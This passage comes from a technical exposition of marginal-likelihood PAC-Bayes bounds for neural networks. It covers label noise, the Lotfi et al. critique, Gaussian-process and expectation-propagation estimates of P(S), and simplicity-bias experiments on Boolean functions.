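In the cases discussed so far, the error tends to zero as the training set grows. Some data are hard because part of the labelling is unpredictable, and the error on such data levels off above zero.

Suppose someone flips each label independently with probability 10%, and the posterior has learned everything except the flips. It gives the next label a probability of 0.9 if nobody flipped it and 0.1 otherwise. The average cost is

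0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.325 nats.

No prior can achieve an average negative log probability below 0.325 nats in the long run, because that is the entropy of the flips. The total now grows in proportion to m, and the error bound tends to 1 − e^(−0.325), or about 28%.

A function drawn from the posterior assigns one label to each input. On new inputs it gives the flipped label 10% of the time, and the noise independently flips 10% of the labels, so the two disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. More data will not close the gap between this 18% error and the 28% bound. The gap comes from the logarithm, since the rare labels with probability 0.1 contribute about 70% of the total negative log-probability.

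| Share of labels flipped | Error of a posterior draw on noisy labels | Limit of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 27.8% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 43.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

These figures describe the best case, in which the posterior has separated the rule from the noise. If the network's prior gives the rule low probability, the marginal likelihood is lower still. Experiments must determine which rules have low prior probability in real networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues argued in 2018 that complex rules do.

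Noise also affects realizability. If each label is flipped independently with probability 10% every time an example is drawn, even the best function has an error of 10%, so the data are not realizable. The proof requires only that some function fit the training set, and an expressive network can do so as long as no input appears twice. If an input does appear twice, its two labels differ with probability 18%, and one conflict makes P(S) zero and the posterior undefined. Deciding the flip only once for each input prevents such conflicts. The data are then realizable if the prior gives some probability to the resulting irregular function, though fitting the flips takes just as many nats.

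### When learning curves cross

P(S) can rank two models wrongly because it reflects the loss on every label, starting with the first. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) centre a broad critique on this problem in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*. They argue that the marginal likelihood is the probability that the prior would generate the training data, whereas someone choosing between models wants to know how well each posterior predicts new data.

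Suppose two models learn from the same 1,000 labels. Model A has a log loss of 2 nats on each of the first 100 labels and 0.05 on each later one, a total of 245. Model B has a loss of 0.2 nats on every label, a total of 200. Model B therefore has the higher P(S), by a factor of e^45, and the lower error bound (19.5% against 23.0%, with δ = γ = 0.01). But model A now gives the next label a probability of about 95%, and model B only 82%. Both bounds are valid, but they rank the models in the wrong order for predicting new labels. The total losses become equal only at 1,300 labels, although model A has been the better predictor since the 101st.

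The example exaggerates the danger for two-label classification. A loss of 2 nats per label is far worse than the 0.693 of coin flipping, so model A must start with a prior that strongly favors the wrong labels. A vague prior gives a loss of about 0.693 nats per label until the model has learned something. At that starting loss, model A's total would exceed model B's only if model A learned nothing from its first 234 labels. For predictions of continuous quantities, the loss from a vague prior has no such limit, because a wide enough prior can give the observed values an arbitrarily low probability density.

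The cleanest experiments in the critique do concern continuous quantities. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, and compared a nine-frequency model with a three-frequency one. The log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for the three-frequency model and 28.9 for the nine-frequency model, although the nine-frequency model fitted the true function much better. On average, the nine-frequency model predicted better from about 50 points on, but its marginal likelihood was lower until there were nearly 300.

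Changing the prior removed the conflict. The nine-frequency model's original prior gave every frequency an equally large expected amplitude, while the true amplitudes shrank as frequency rose. When Lotfi and colleagues built this decline into the prior, the model matched the smaller one on marginal likelihood and still predicted better. The low original score correctly reflected a poor match between prior and data, which P(S) is supposed to detect as a measure of inductive bias, but it was a poor guide to which model to use after 100 points.

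Lotfi and colleagues also compared 25 convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. When the prior kept the weights small, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. As the prior was widened, the correlation turned negative, even though accuracy hardly changed. This evidence bears less directly on P(S) because they estimated the marginal likelihood with the Laplace approximation, which fits a single Gaussian around one trained solution. They point out that this approximation, unlike the exact marginal likelihood, penalizes networks for having many weights. They reply that most of their other experiments used exact values and showed the same pattern. But those experiments did not measure the probability of fitting class labels, which can be much less sensitive to the width of the prior. For example, suppose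 a network has no biases (constants added to each unit's input) and its units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Multiplying all its weights by the same positive number then changes no label, so P(S) does not depend on the overall scale of the weights.

Two further points in the critique apply to any version of the measure. First, adjusting a prior to raise the marginal likelihood can concentrate it on functions that merely reproduce the training data. Lotfi and colleagues demonstrated this with a Gaussian process whose mean function was a small neural network. After they tuned the network's weights on 50 points, the model made confident, incorrect predictions beyond them. Dividing δ by the number of candidate priors cannot restore the guarantee, because continuous tuning does not choose from a finite list. Second, PAC-Bayes bounds of this kind apply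 to single draws from the posterior, whereas Bayesian practitioners usually average predictions over the whole posterior. In the example with 10% label noise, a majority vote over the posterior has an error of 10%, compared with 18% for a single draw, but P(S) is the same in both cases.

### Leaving out the first labels

Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which omits the log losses on the first k labels. With k = 100, the total log loss is 45 nats for model A and 180 for model B, so the measure favors model A, the better predictor. If the split is fixed in advance and the posterior after the first 100 labels is used as the prior for the remaining 900, the error bound is 6.6% for model A and 19.6% for model B. For the power law with α = 0.3 and C = 1, omitting the first half of the labels reduces the ratio of average log loss to error from 1.43 to 1.10.

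Fong and Holmes had suggested a similar remedy, which they call preparatory training. They calculated that a tenth of the terms in the marginal likelihood come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the training data. In their example, 100 noisy points lie around a straight line, and the candidate models are a constant, a line and a parabola. With a very wide prior on the slope and curvature, the log marginal likelihood is higher for the constant (−158.8) than for the line (−160.8). After preparatory training on 10% of the data, the line scores highest under all three priors they tried.

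In the experiments of Lotfi and colleagues, the conditional version preferred the nine-frequency model. It also correlated positively with the accuracy of the image networks, whether the prior was narrow or wide. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were accurate but overconfident. The conditional version also worked better for tuning Gaussian processes that take their inputs from a neural network, mainly when there were few training examples.

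For the image networks, however, Lotfi and colleagues trained on 80% of the training data, used 5% to adjust the Laplace approximation and scored the predictions on the remaining 15%. This is close to an ordinary test on held-out data, so it is not surprising that the score tracks accuracy. They accept the resemblance to cross-validation and do not consider it a defect, but it is a defect for measuring inductive bias, because a score that starts after thousands of labels combines the network's original bias with what it learned from those labels. The conditional version can also fail in the same way as the original if the curves cross among the labels it keeps.

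Later authors disagree about how much the critique matters. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) argues that, by PAC-Bayes theorems, a high marginal likelihood does guarantee good performance on new data, and calls the debate "far from concluded". *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) agrees with Lotfi and colleagues that a model with a higher marginal likelihood need not predict better, even when training and test data come from the same source. *On Bayesian Model Selection*, a blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, concludes that the right criterion depends on the context and the goal.

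The first two positions are compatible. A PAC-Bayes bound limits each model's error separately, so the model with the higher bound can still have the lower error. Lotfi and colleagues accept the PAC-Bayes connection and deny only that it justifies choosing models by marginal likelihood.

How often P(S) ranks networks wrongly then depends on how often their learning curves cross. Suppose two networks follow power laws with exponents 0.4 and 0.3 and the same C, and the steeper curve starts out higher. After the curves cross, P(S) ranks the wrong network higher until the training set is about 4.7 times as large as it was at the crossing, whatever the values of b. If the exponents are equal, the curves never cross and P(S) gives the right order. Valle-Pérez and Louis found that the exponent varies much more between datasets than between architectures trained on the same dataset, which supports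 using P(S) to compare architectures.

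## How the probability is estimated for real networks

Guess and Check needs about 1/P(S) attempts on average, so drawing random networks cannot measure P(S) for ordinary training sets. Error bounds published by Valle Pérez and colleagues for networks trained on 10,000 images imply that ln(1/P(S)) ranges from about 1,400 for a convolutional network on MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 7,300 for a fully connected network on CIFAR10. A computer that had tested a billion random networks per second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10^26, enough to expect one success if ln(1/P(S)) were 61.

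Pakman and colleagues report that earlier experiments with Guess and Check used at most 32 training examples. With a uniform prior over labelings, matching even 32 binary labels would take an average of 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, attempts.

Valle-Pérez and colleagues avoided the search by replacing the random network with an infinitely wide one, whose outputs follow a Gaussian distribution. They then estimated how likely that distribution is to produce the right labels. Valle-Pérez and Louis later applied the same procedure to 19 architectures.

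### The Gaussian-process limit

A network's output on an input x is a weighted sum of the values of the units in its last hidden layer. If the weights are random and independent and the layer has many units, the central limit theorem makes this sum nearly Gaussian. By the same reasoning, in the limit of infinitely wide layers, the outputs f(x_1), …, f(x_m) on any m inputs are jointly Gaussian, with mean zero and a covariance matrix K. Such a random function is a Gaussian process, and the formula k(x, x′) for the entries of K is its kernel. The network gives the label 1 if the output is positive and 0 otherwise.

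For fully connected networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which set negative inputs to zero, the kernel has an exact formula. Suppose the weights entering a layer have variance σ_w² divided by the number of values that enter it, and the biases have variance σ_b². For inputs with D components, the first hidden layer receives sums with covariance

K⁰(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·x′)/D,

and each hidden layer then transforms the covariance as follows:

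K^(l+1)(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) · √(K^l(x, x) K^l(x′, x′)) · [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ],

where θ is the angle whose cosine is the correlation K^l(x, x′)/√(K^l(x, x) K^l(x′, x′)). With L hidden layers, K^L is the covariance of the outputs. The expression in brackets comes from averaging the product of two ReLU values over Gaussian inputs, and Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul published the result in 2009 as the arccosine kernel.

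Without biases, two inputs at right angles have a correlation of 0. The correlation between their outputs is 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Added depth therefore shifts the prior towards functions that give many inputs the same label.

The number of units per layer does not appear in the formula, so the limit gives the same P(S) for a narrow network as for a wide one. The kernel also stays fixed, whereas training can change a real network's features. To test the limit at a finite width, Valle Pérez and colleagues took ten MNIST images and a network with two hidden layers of 784 units. Ten images have only 1,024 possible labelings, few enough to count how often each one appears. They drew ten million labelings from the random network, and the frequencies agreed very closely with those from the Gaussian process. However, the test could easily miss a small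 error per label that adds up over thousands of labels.

### Estimating the kernel by sampling

Exact recursions are impractical for complicated architectures. Valle-Pérez and Louis instead estimate the kernel from M random networks, using a method that Roman Novak and colleagues proposed in 2018:

k̂(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/(Mn)) · Σ_r Σ_c h_c(x; w_r) h_c(x′; w_r).

Here n is the number of units in the last hidden layer, and h_c(x; w_r) is the value of unit c on input x in the r-th random network. The estimator multiplies each unit's values on the two inputs and averages the products over all units and networks. Computing it only requires running the networks, so it works for any architecture whose final layer is fully connected.

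Novak and colleagues argue that the sampling error is of order 1/√(Mn). Valle-Pérez and Louis set M to a tenth of the training set size. For 10,000 examples and a last layer of n = 1,000 units, M is also 1,000, and the error in a single entry is around 0.1%. The relative error can be much larger for combinations of outputs that hardly vary, and these combinations matter when the labels are irregular.

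### From covariances to a probability

Let z_i be the output on training input i if its label is 1, and minus that output if its label is 0. The network fits the training set exactly when every z_i is positive, so

P(S) = Pr(z_1 > 0, …, z_m > 0).

The vector z is Gaussian with the same covariances as the outputs, except that the covariance changes sign for each pair of inputs with different labels.

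For two inputs whose outputs have correlation ρ, the probability that both z_1 and z_2 are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π) if the labels agree. With ρ = 0.9, the labels (1,1) have probability 0.428. For the labels (1,0), the correlation between z_1 and z_2 is −0.9, and the probability is 0.072. By symmetry, (0,0) has the same probability as (1,1), and (0,1) has the same probability as (1,0), so the four probabilities sum to one. The first label contributes 0.69 nats to the negative log-probability in either case, while the second contributes 0.16 nats if it agrees with the first and 1.94 if it does not.

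Correlations have a large effect when there are many labels. If the outputs are independent, 10,000 labels cost 6,931 nats, as with a uniform prior. If every pair of outputs has correlation 1/2 and all the labels are 1, P(S) is exactly 1/(m + 1), and 10,000 labels cost only 9.2 nats. (Each output then behaves like the difference between a variable of its own and one shared variable. All the differences are positive only if the shared variable is the smallest of the m + 1.)

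For general covariances there is no such formula beyond a few inputs, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used an approximation.

### Expectation propagation

Expectation propagation (EP) replaces each condition z_i > 0 with a Gaussian-shaped factor. The product of the prior and all the factors is then Gaussian too, apart from its scale, and is easy to integrate. The difficulty is choosing the factors, because the best factor for one label depends on the others. EP improves them one at a time:

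1. Start with the Gaussian prior for z and a constant factor for every label.
2. Pick a label i and divide its factor out of the current product. What remains gives z_i a Gaussian distribution, with some mean μ and standard deviation s, that takes account of all the other labels.
3. Apply the exact condition z_i > 0 to this Gaussian. Let h = μ/s and λ = φ(h)/Φ(h), where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(h) is the area under it to the left of h. The condition holds with probability Φ(h), and the part of the Gaussian above zero has mean μ + sλ and variance s²(1 − λ(λ + h)).
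4. Choose a new factor for label i that reproduces this probability, mean and variance.
5. Update the means and covariances of all the outputs, then move to the next label. Keep cycling through the labels until the factors stop changing.
6. Integrate the product of the prior and all the factors. The result is the estimate of P(S).

In the two-input case with labels (1,1), the first label has probability 0.5. The half of the bell curve above zero has mean 0.798 and variance 0.363, and EP approximates it with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. Because the correlation is 0.9, the second output has mean 0.718 and variance 0.484, and it is positive with probability 0.849. After one pass the estimate is 0.5 × 0.849 = 0.424. EP then returns to the first label, recalculates its factor to account for the second, and repeats until the estimate settles at 0.415.

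| Labels | Exact probability | EP after one pass | EP after convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), and the same for (0,0) | 0.428 | 0.424 | 0.415 |
| (1,0), and the same for (0,1) | 0.072 | 0.076 | 0.072 |
| Sum over all four | 1 | 1 | 0.975 |

The error arises because a Gaussian factor can match the mean and variance of half a bell curve but not its skew. The one-pass estimates add up to one because they are products of conditional probabilities, but the converged estimates need not. Repeated passes make the estimate for (1,1) worse in this example, but they are still useful in larger problems, where the result of a single pass depends on the order of the examples.

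### What the calculation costs

Running 0.1m random networks on m inputs takes 0.1m² network evaluations, or ten million for 10,000 examples. Valle-Pérez and Louis note that this work is easy to spread over many processors and that a wider last layer reduces it. The computation EP requires grows like m³, because each pass updates m factors and each update changes all m² covariances. EP therefore takes about a thousand times more computation for 100,000 examples than for 10,000.

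Memory is also a constraint. At eight bytes per entry, the covariance matrix takes 0.8 gigabytes for 10,000 examples, 80 gigabytes for 100,000 and about 13 terabytes for the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet. Valle-Pérez and Louis put the practical limit at about 100,000 examples, unless the matrix has a special structure such as low rank. Their results for larger training sets omit some architectures because they reached the limit of their own budget sooner. For small training sets, Daniel Park and colleagues found in 2020 that calculations with the Gaussian-process limit can take an amount of computation comparable to training the network.

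### How large the errors are

The bound divides ln P(S) by m, so a large error in ln P(S) can have a small effect on the bound. In the earlier example with 10,000 labels and ln(1/P(S)) = 2,000, the bound was 18.3%. Underestimating or overestimating ln(1/P(S)) by 10% would change the estimate of P(S) by a factor of e^200, but would change the bound only to 16.6% or 19.9%.

Valle Pérez and colleagues compared EP with the Laplace approximation, which here fits a Gaussian around the most probable set of outputs given the labels. On 1,000 inputs, the two values of ln P(S) differed by less than about 10%. This agreement is only moderately reassuring, since both methods replace a lopsided distribution with a Gaussian and could be wrong in the same direction. On input sets small enough to count how often random networks produce each labeling, both approximations correlated with those frequencies,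 but EP appeared to overestimate the probabilities. In the two-input example, EP underestimates the more likely labelings and slightly overestimates the others, so the direction of the error depends on the labels.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) checked the EP estimates on a larger problem, using a fully connected network with 10,000 MNIST training images and 100 test images. Dividing the EP estimate for the training and test labels together by the estimate for the training labels alone gives the posterior probability of one labeling of the test images. These probabilities must add up to one over all 2^100 labelings. They estimated a total of about 0.1 from a sample of labelings at each error rate. They call the agreement encouraging and suggest that the sample may have missed a few very probable labelings. The tenfold shortfall is only 0.023 nats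 per label when spread over the 100 test labels. But the division may cancel errors that the two estimates share, so the check is weak evidence about the accuracy of P(S) for the training set itself.

Valle-Pérez and Louis report that EP seems to introduce a systematic error that follows a power law in the training set size. Such an error is worse for learning curves than for single bounds. For example, if EP multiplied the bound by m^0.05, the distortion would grow by only 12% between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, but the estimated exponent would be wrong by 0.05 no matter how much data were used.

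The procedure also handles only two classes. With ten classes, the network has ten outputs per input, and the output for the correct class must be the largest, which gives nine conditions per example instead of one. Valle-Pérez and Louis therefore merged the classes of each dataset into two groups, with five classes in each group if there were ten and roughly half in each if there were more. This restricts the range of problems but introduces no error into the bound for the merged task.

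### Which errors void the guarantee

The theorem holds for any prior fixed before anyone sees the data, and a Gaussian process is such a prior. An exact value of P(S) for the Gaussian process would therefore give a rigorous bound on functions drawn from its posterior, which correspond to infinitely wide networks. Noise in the sampled kernel does not invalidate the bound, because the random networks used for sampling define a slightly different Gaussian process, and the theorem applies to that process as long as the networks are chosen without using the data.

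The bound is no longer guaranteed to hold for a network of finite width, because the network's true P(S) may be smaller than the Gaussian-process value. Valle-Pérez and Louis have no rigorous limit on the difference, but they suggest that published finite-width corrections might help.

When EP is used to estimate P(S), the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold, even for the infinitely wide network. An overestimate of P(S) makes the bound too low, and no theorem limits how far EP can overestimate. The bounds in the experiments are therefore approximations to guaranteed bounds, even if training with SGD resembles drawing from the posterior.

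One could restore the guarantee for the Gaussian process with an unbiased estimator of P(S), such as the Geweke–Hajivassiliou–Keane sampler used in econometrics. It draws z_1 from its distribution restricted to positive values, then z_2 from its distribution given z_1, also restricted to positive values, and so on. It then multiplies together the probabilities that each z_i is positive given the earlier draws. The expected value of this product is exactly P(S), so by Markov's inequality a single product exceeds 100 times P(S) at most 1% of the time. Dividing the product by 100 before using it in the theorem therefore gives a valid bound, but adds 4.6 to the numerator and another 1% chance of failure. With thousands of labels, a typical product could fall far below P(S), which would loosen the bound but not invalidate it.

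### Estimates of related quantities

Treating classification as regression makes the Gaussian-process calculation exact. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* uses this approach for some comparisons, with the labels coded as −1 and 1 and a small noise variance σ² = 0.002. For a vector y of such labels, the log marginal likelihood is

−½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ ln det(K + σ²I) − (m/2) ln 2π.

This is the log of a probability density for outputs close to −1 and 1, whereas P(S) is the probability that the outputs have the right signs. For example, in a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by ten changes this density but not P(S).

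Laplace approximations around trained weights apply to much larger training sets, because they need no m × m matrix. Let w* be the trained weights, d their number, p(w*) the prior density there, and H the matrix of second derivatives of −ln[p(S|w)p(w)] at w*. The approximation is

ln p(S) ≈ ln p(S|w*) + ln p(w*) + (d/2) ln 2π − ½ ln det H.

For a deep network, H is far too large to store, so Alexander Immer and colleagues (2021) used simplified versions of H to make the calculation practical. Here p(S|w) is the product of the probabilities that the network assigns to the correct labels. The calculation would fail with the all-or-nothing likelihood behind P(S), because that likelihood is constant around almost every solution and so has no curvature. The approximation also covers only one peak and omits the equivalent peaks produced by reordering hidden units. A Laplace estimate may still be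 useful for comparing models, but it cannot replace P(S) in the theorem.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the probability that random weights land in a region around one trained network. Weights belong to this region if their output probabilities stay close to the trained network's, with an average KL divergence below 0.01 nats on held-out data, and if the same is true of all weights on the straight line between them and the trained weights.

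To estimate the region's volume, Scherlis and Belrose pick a random direction u and search along it for the distance r(u) at which the divergence reaches the threshold. The volume is proportional to the average of r(u)^d over all directions. Estimates from random directions are correct on average, but a typical estimate is far too low because the largest distances dominate the average and are almost never sampled. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the rest. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 10, but a random direction in a high-dimensional space nearly always gives a distance of about 1.4. The estimate is then too small by a factor of about 7^d, or roughly 850,000 orders of magnitude for a million weights.

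Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the change. They identify these directions from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam, a popular variant of SGD, already stores. Large overestimates remain improbable, again by Markov's inequality, so Scherlis and Belrose treat a higher estimate as more accurate. They say they do not know how close even the improved estimates are to the true values.

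For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), or nearly 12 orders of magnitude per weight. The estimate depends on the threshold. For small thresholds, the results are consistent with a volume proportional to the threshold raised to the power d/2, where d is the number of weights, so a threshold ten times smaller would lower the probability by about another 15 million orders of magnitude.

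If every network in such a region fits the training set, the region's probability is a lower limit on P(S), but an extremely loose one. The CIFAR10 training set has 50,000 labels in ten classes, so even a prior that made all labelings equally likely would give the correct one a probability of 10^(−50,000). The local estimates for large networks have negative exponents in the millions or beyond. Most of this difference arises because the region specifies the weights and outputs more precisely than fitting the labels requires. Density-of-states sampling explores the whole fitting region, but Pakman and colleagues have applied it only with up to 600 training examples and 151,862 two-valued weights.

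However, local volume can distinguish networks that share the same P(S). Scherlis and Belrose trained two copies of a convolutional network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR10, one of them with an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both copies reached a low training loss, but the copy with the extra term generalized worse and ended with a smaller estimated local volume. For much of training its estimated volume was the larger of the two, and this changed only after about 30,000 steps.

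## Experiments on small Boolean problems

A Boolean function takes binary inputs and returns 0 or 1. With seven inputs there are only 2^7 = 128 cases to label, so a string of 128 labels fully describes the function a network computes. There are 2^128 such strings, or about 3.4 × 10^38, which is far too many to list, but random weights produce some of them so often that counting gives a good estimate of their probability. Researchers can therefore estimate P(f) for these functions without the Gaussian-process limit or expectation propagation, and test directly whether networks generalize because random weights tend to produce simple functions.

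### Counting functions

In 2018 Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one output. They drew its weights up to 10^10 times and ranked the resulting functions by how often each appeared. If every function were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in that many draws would be about 10^(−19). Instead, many functions recurred, and their frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law, which makes probability inversely proportional to rank. For 2^128 functions the law is

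P(f) = 1/((128 ln 2) × rank) ≈ 0.0113/rank,

because the sum of 1/rank over all the ranks is about ln 2^128. The most common function then has a probability of about 1.1% and the rarest about 3 × 10^(−41). Sampling reaches only the top of this range. Under Zipf's law, functions with a probability of at least 10^(−8) account for about 16% of all draws, so a sample of 10^8 consists mostly of functions too rare to measure.

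Valle Pérez and colleagues plotted frequency against complexity for 10^8 draws to find out which functions were common, leaving out functions that appeared only once. Kolmogorov complexity, the ideal measure, is the length of the shortest program that prints a function's string of labels. Because no algorithm can compute it, they used a score based on a compression method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. The method cuts the string into words, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred earlier. For a string of n labels, the score K is log₂ n multiplied by the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, except that constant strings get log₂ n.

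With 128 labels, a constant function scores 7. The alternating string 0101… scores 21, because it consists of the words 0 and 1 followed by a long remainder that repeats them. The score depends on the order of the inputs, which here is ascending binary order. Other measures, such as the number of operations in a Boolean expression for the function, correlate with the score, so the choice of compression method probably matters little.

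### The simplicity-bias bound

The frequencies fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, and they were consistent with an upper bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

The constants a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure, but not on f. If a = 1, each extra word in a string of 128 labels lowers the upper bound by a factor of 128.

The bound is modelled on a theorem that Leonid Levin proved in 1974 about computers running random programs. A program of L bits has probability 2^(−L), so strings with short programs appear often. Levin showed that a string's probability lies between 2^(−K) and a constant multiple of 2^(−K), where K is now the true Kolmogorov complexity. Mingard and colleagues note that his proof of the upper limit fails for any probability distribution that a computer can calculate, so it does not apply directly to neural networks. The version for networks replaces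 K with a computable score, and the main evidence for it is that sampled frequencies satisfy it.

Proofs exist for special cases. A perceptron is a network with no hidden layer. If it has no bias term and its weights come from any of a broad class of distributions, every possible number of 1s among its labels is equally likely. With seven Boolean inputs, the input 0000000 always gets the label 0, so the number of 1s ranges from 0 to 127. The all-0 function therefore has probability 1/128, compared with 2^(−128) under a uniform prior. For infinitely wide ReLU networks, this bias toward labels that are mostly 0 or mostly 1 grows with every added layer.

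The inequality does not explain why P(S) is high for a simple target. P(S) is at least as large as the P(f) of any function that fits the training set, so it is high if the target itself is common. But the inequality implies only that complex functions are rare, which does not guarantee that a given simple function is common.

Some simple functions are rare too. In experiments with five inputs, Mingard and colleagues used the targets 0011 and 1001, each repeated eight times to give 32 labels. The first target copies the fourth input bit, and the second is 1 when the last two bits agree. Both strings break into four words whether read forwards or backwards, so both have a complexity score of 20, but the second never appeared in 10^8 random draws. An average function with five inputs has a probability of 2.3 × 10^(−10), so this absence shows that the second target isn't strongly favored, but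 not that it is less likely than average. Parity is harder still, and trained networks can do worse than chance on it.

Theory partly explains such cases. A simple function far below the ceiling must come from unusually compressible weights, which are rare. Such functions therefore have a small total probability, and most functions produced by random sampling lie near the ceiling. This does not show that a particular target function lies near the ceiling, since the target need not resemble a random draw from the prior.

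### Weakening the bias

In the 2018 experiments, simplicity bias and good generalization occurred together, but another property of the networks could have caused the generalization. Testing this requires changing the bias, which is difficult with ReLU networks because their prior hardly depends on the scale of the weights. Mingard and colleagues changed it by using tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. The final version of their study, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in January 2025.

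The experiments vary σ_w, which sets the spread of the random weights. In the ordered regime, at small σ_w, signals from different inputs to a deep tanh network become more similar with each layer. In the chaotic regime, at large σ_w, signals from even similar inputs drift apart. In the limit of infinite width, depth and σ_w, the outputs on different inputs become independent, so every function has the same probability, 2^(−128), and the network has no inductive bias.

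The main network had seven inputs and ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units. Mingard and colleagues drew its weights 10^8 times at each of several values of σ_w between 1 and 8. They then trained networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 on targets ranging from very simple to very complex. Each network trained on 64 of the 128 labels until it got them all right, and its error is the share of the other 64 that it got wrong. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target.

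About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 labels, and a learner that picks one of them uniformly has an error of 50%. On simple targets, networks with σ_w = 1 did far better than that, and significantly better than networks with σ_w = 8. The gap between the two narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on the most complex targets. Training usually ended in a function simpler than the target when σ_w = 1 and more complex than the target when σ_w = 8.

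The networks with σ_w = 8 still had a strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that their simplest functions were about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. To see why this is too little, one has to count functions as well as weigh them. About 2^K strings have complexity K, so if a function of complexity K has probability proportional to 2^(−cK), the total probability at that complexity is

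P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−cK) = 2^((1−c)K).

At c = 1 the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely, which is close to the distribution in the samples for σ_w = 1. At c = 0.8, functions of a given complexity have about a million times the total probability of functions 100 bits simpler, although each complex function is much less likely than each simpler one. A modest weakening of the bias therefore gives the learner mostly complex functions.

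The effect on the error bound is large. If the target is the most common function under the Zipf prior, with a probability of 1.1%, then ln(1/P(S)) is at most 4.5, and the marginal-likelihood bound for 64 labels and δ = γ = 0.1 is at most 19%. For σ_w = 8, the estimate for the simplest functions corresponds to a probability of about 3 × 10^(−14). If only the target contributes to P(S), the bound is then 47%, hardly better than guessing. When the 64 labels are incompressible, no simple function fits them and only about one complex function in 2^64 does, so P(S) is about 2^(−64) or less under either prior.

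Another experiment limited the complexity of the functions a learner could return. The training set had 100 labels, which left 2^28 fitting functions, few enough to enumerate. The uniform learner did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and its error increased steadily as the limit rose. The error of the σ_w = 1 networks hardly changed, since they rarely returned the more complex functions that a higher limit allowed. In 10,000 samples they found no solution with a complexity much above 70, while the σ_w = 8 networks found none much below it.

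### Predicting what training finds

These comparisons involve trained networks, so the optimiser could still be responsible for the difference. Mingard and colleagues therefore tried to predict the results of training from the prior and the target alone. Averaged over training sets of size m, a function with error ε has a posterior probability roughly proportional to P(f)(1 − ε)^m. Nobody can evaluate this for 2^128 functions, so they grouped functions by complexity and used

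P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × the average of (1 − ε)^m over the five functions of complexity K with the lowest error.

The first factor depends only on the network and the second only on the target. To find the low-error functions, they checked every function that differs from the target in at most five labels, about 276 million functions, and sampled others. They then compared the predicted distribution of complexities with the distribution for 1,000 trained networks.

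The prediction reproduced the main trends for three targets, both values of σ_w and several training set sizes. With more training data, both distributions narrowed around the complexity of the target. Using one or fifty low-error functions instead of five changed little.

The agreement is impressive for such a crude formula, but it concerns only complexity. Two learners could match on this test without ever returning the same function. Researchers have made function-by-function comparisons on image data. The formula also allows training examples to repeat, whereas the inputs in each training set here were distinct. For a function with three wrong labels out of 128, it gives a 21.9% chance of fitting 64 examples, but the true figure is 12.2%. This matters less than it would in a proof, because Mingard and colleagues present the formula as an approximation justified by its results.

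### What the referees objected to

In the *Peer Review File* published by *Nature Communications*, one anonymous referee called a ten-layer network with seven binary inputs "extremely unrealistic" and did not change that view after two rounds of replies. Mingard and colleagues answered that physicists learned about magnets from the Ising model, which omits nearly everything about real magnets. Their small network can express all 2^128 Boolean functions of its inputs, so it could overfit, and they ask why it does not. They separate this question from how to improve a network that already generalizes, where they agree that size and training details matter.

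Another experiment used 128 binary inputs. An ordinary network again generalized on simple targets and failed on complex ones, while networks with a slightly larger σ_w did not generalize at all. This addresses one weakness of the small problem, where the training set contains half of all possible inputs. In the larger problem, any feasible training set contains almost none of the 2^128 possible inputs. But nobody can count functions at that size, so the experiment confirms the pattern in the errors but not its explanation in terms of P(f).

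Another referee doubted that the puzzle was still open. For infinitely wide networks, existing theory already gives the error from the kernel, and the error is low when a few of the kernel's dominant patterns can describe the target. Mingard and colleagues replied that such theory gives the size of the error but does not explain why a task and a kernel match, and that explaining a match requires looking at the functions the learner could have chosen but did not. The reply is fair, though their own study takes the simplicity of the target as given. The same referee asked at what value of σ_w chaos begins. The threshold is σ_w = 1 for infinitely deep networks, but with ten layers P(K) changes noticeably only from about σ_w = 1.5.

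A third request was for a statistical test of whether the predicted and observed distributions match, and the final version includes several. Finding no significant difference would be weak evidence of a match, because small samples from quite different distributions can produce the same result.

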